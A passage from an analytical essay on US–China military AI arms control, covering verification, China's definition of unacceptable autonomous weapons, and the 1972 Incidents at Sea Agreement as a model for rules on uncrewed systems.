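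Limits on where systems can operate are easier to check. Two navies could agree to keep uncrewed boats at least five miles from each other's warships, and crews on both sides would notice a violation. A cap on the computing power used to train models would rely on monitoring large data centres, which satellites can see, but it would not restrict a small targeting model that fits on a drone.

Intelligence services could do some of the checking that a safety agreement would require. The White House has ordered US agencies to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI, including its "applications and uses". The aim is to help the United States compete, but checking compliance with an agreement would require much the same information.

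Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because private companies lead AI development and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. That seems right, because the nuclear promise and notification of accidents are compatible with nearly everything in the strategies, and shared test methods mainly need a forum. Strict limits would require governments to give up things they have publicly said they want.

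### Do goals of dominance rule out limits?

In NSPM-11, the White House promises to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It also wants "technological overmatch", a lead large enough to overwhelm an opponent. Taken literally, these goals are incompatible with holding the United States and its adversaries to the same limits on the AI capabilities that provide the advantage.

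The American goal of dominance rules out much less than its tone suggests. An equal cap on weapons could conflict with it. Suppose the United States would otherwise field 5,000 autonomous drones and China 3,000, and they agree on 1,000 each. The United States would lose its lead in numbers, though an administration could still claim a lead in quality. But Washington would give up no advantage it wants by promising to keep AI out of launch decisions, or by agreeing to phone the other side about a stray boat.

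The side that is ahead may favour limits that freeze its lead, which gives the side that is behind a reason to oppose them. Fujimoto and Benz describe how early American nuclear policy aimed to lock in an advantage, and the main treaties came only after the gap had narrowed. If AI follows that pattern, Washington and Beijing will negotiate limits when they consider themselves roughly equal. In the race model with public capabilities, that is also when they would cut safety most. The nuclear precedent has itself weakened, because New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

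More than four years before the White House memorandum, China's foreign ministry asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". A Chinese negotiator could quote that request against the memorandum. An American negotiator could respond by asking whether "overtaking on a bend", a Chinese general's phrase for the army's hopes, is any different. They would still have to agree on specific limits, such as how many drones each side may have.

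### What do the accusations do?

The White House accuses competitors of neglecting human oversight without naming a country or giving examples. China's State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements, and of carrying out cyberattacks on other nations' critical infrastructure.

These charges obstruct agreements in different ways. An American official who believes that China neglects oversight will have little trust in a Chinese promise of human control. But the same official should expect more Chinese accidents, and so value prompt notice of them more. A Chinese official who believes that Washington abandons agreements will be reluctant to give up anything that takes years to rebuild.

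The Chinese charge about withdrawals is easier to check than the American charge. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. It also reversed its position on military AI at the UN within one year. The American charge may be true, but there is little public evidence about how Chinese operators supervise military AI. The best-known recent cases in which oversight seems to have failed involve an American strike and a Russian drone.

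Washington and Beijing both appeal to human oversight as a standard. Washington accuses a rival of neglecting it, which implies that Washington values oversight, and Beijing says all relevant weapons must stay under human control. Negotiators could start from that shared standard. They would do best with arrangements that benefit both sides every month, so that neither has to trust the other for long.

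### What would China's ban cover?

China told the UN expert group in 2022 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It gave such weapons five basic characteristics, paraphrased here:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill or maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
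5. They learn on their own and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

The ban in China's paper must apply only to weapons with all five characteristics. The wording could also be read as requiring just one, but that would ban every rifle, since rifles are lethal, and China doesn't propose that. The table shows what remains under the first reading.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
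|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ordinary landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that hunts T-72 tanks, with a working radio link | Yes | Arguably | No | No | No |
| The same drone after jamming has cut the link | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless engineers programmed it to break off | No | No |

China could support this ban without cancelling any known programme, because the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. Even landmines fall outside it, since they do not learn, and the drone that most worries diplomats has at most three of the five. No general would want a weapon with all five, because it would kill anyone in its way, which the laws of war already forbid.

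Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an influential definition that closely resembles the fifth characteristic, without saying whose it is. They argue that such extreme thresholds leave out most weapons in or near service, and so prevent oversight of the systems that armies use.

China's paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which always remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. The jammed drone fails this much stricter test, so it is neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable", like most of the weapons that states argue about. If China agreed to forbid every weapon that fails this test, it would be proposing one of the strongest rules under discussion.

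Other governments also leave themselves room to develop autonomous weapons. France rejects only lethal weapons that are fully autonomous. The American definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough that critics say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, but the Pentagon doesn't prohibit weapons that meet the definition. The two policies have much the same practical effect.

Better definitions are available. According to Edwards, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The second category could cover a drone whose makers don't know how it behaves in snow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply closer oversight to any system that needs machine learning to function, carries the risks of machine learning, and helps to make or inform decisions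 about lethal force. Their definition would include software that recommends targets to a planning staff, so it is too broad for a ban but suitable for shared testing rules.

China didn't block the definition that the expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026, so its 2022 paper may no longer reflect its position. In its most recent working paper for the treaty's members, China (2025) offers no definition.

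### What did rivals agree in 1972?

American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other for much of the 1960s. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan, and either collision could have led to shooting between nuclear powers.

On 25 May 1972 John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. They agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and would not shine searchlights at each other's bridges. The navies would give several days' warning of dangerous exercises, exchange information about collisions and meet every year to discuss how the rules were working.

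The agreement didn't limit the number of ships, their weapons or where they could sail, and the Soviet navy went on expanding. Serious incidents became less frequent but didn't end. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there.

The agreement needed no inspectors because every captain could see what the other ship was doing. It also left both governments free to keep seeking superiority, so neither had to rewrite its strategy. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement might include a standard radio signal that identifies an uncrewed boat, a minimum distance from crewed ships and a fixed response to jamming, such as stopping and switching on a beacon.

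Such rules could also slow runaway escalation. If two navies have software that answers any attack within two seconds, they could agree that a person must approve any return fire at ships, while still letting the software shoot down incoming missiles. Return fire at a ship two seconds after an attack would show that nobody had approved it. This check is weak because it works only after the shooting starts, but it gives commanders a reason to set their systems to follow the rule beforehand.

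The comparison has two weak points. First, a navy can remove a captain who ignores the rules, but a software update may unintentionally change how an uncrewed boat behaves. Second, the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Washington and Moscow mostly accepted each other's right to sail the high seas, but Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast. Some dangerous approaches are therefore probably policy, and an agreement on accidents does little to prevent them.

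### Are strategies a good guide to bargaining?

There is a strong case that published defence AI policies are a poor guide to how states respond to proposed safety agreements. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, though its directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, had not changed. China, which has published no defence AI strategy, endorsed the 2023 summit statement on military AI but declined to endorse the 2024 one. Britain and France promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but they voted against a UN resolution that called for this.

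Hostile language is also a poor guide to whether a government will sign an agreement. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles. Governments also do much of their bargaining in private, and they have good reasons to publish a tougher position than the one they would accept.

The strategies are more useful for estimating how hard it would be for a government to defend an agreement at home. If the White House accepted a cap on autonomous weapons, it would have to explain why it had given up some of its "decisive and enduring" advantage, and rivals in Congress would quote that phrase. An agreement to give notice of accidents would need little explanation. The strategies can't show whether a president would accept the political difficulty, which depends more on who is in office and what has recently gone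 wrong.

The latest statements from both governments leave more room for small agreements than for large ones. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A radio signal for malfunctioning drones would fit the management he described and could hardly be called regulation.

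Beijing sounds more willing to reach safety agreements. The Party journal *Qiushi* repeated its warning about uncontrolled AI on 27 November, and China calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "the most appropriate forum" for discussing lethal autonomous weapons. But it also emphasises consensus there, which lets Russia, the United States or China itself block any rule. Until 2028, China can support the talks with almost no restriction on its own programmes. A direct American offer to exchange notices of accidents would better test China's willingness, because China would have to accept or refuse it and could not rely on a Russian veto.
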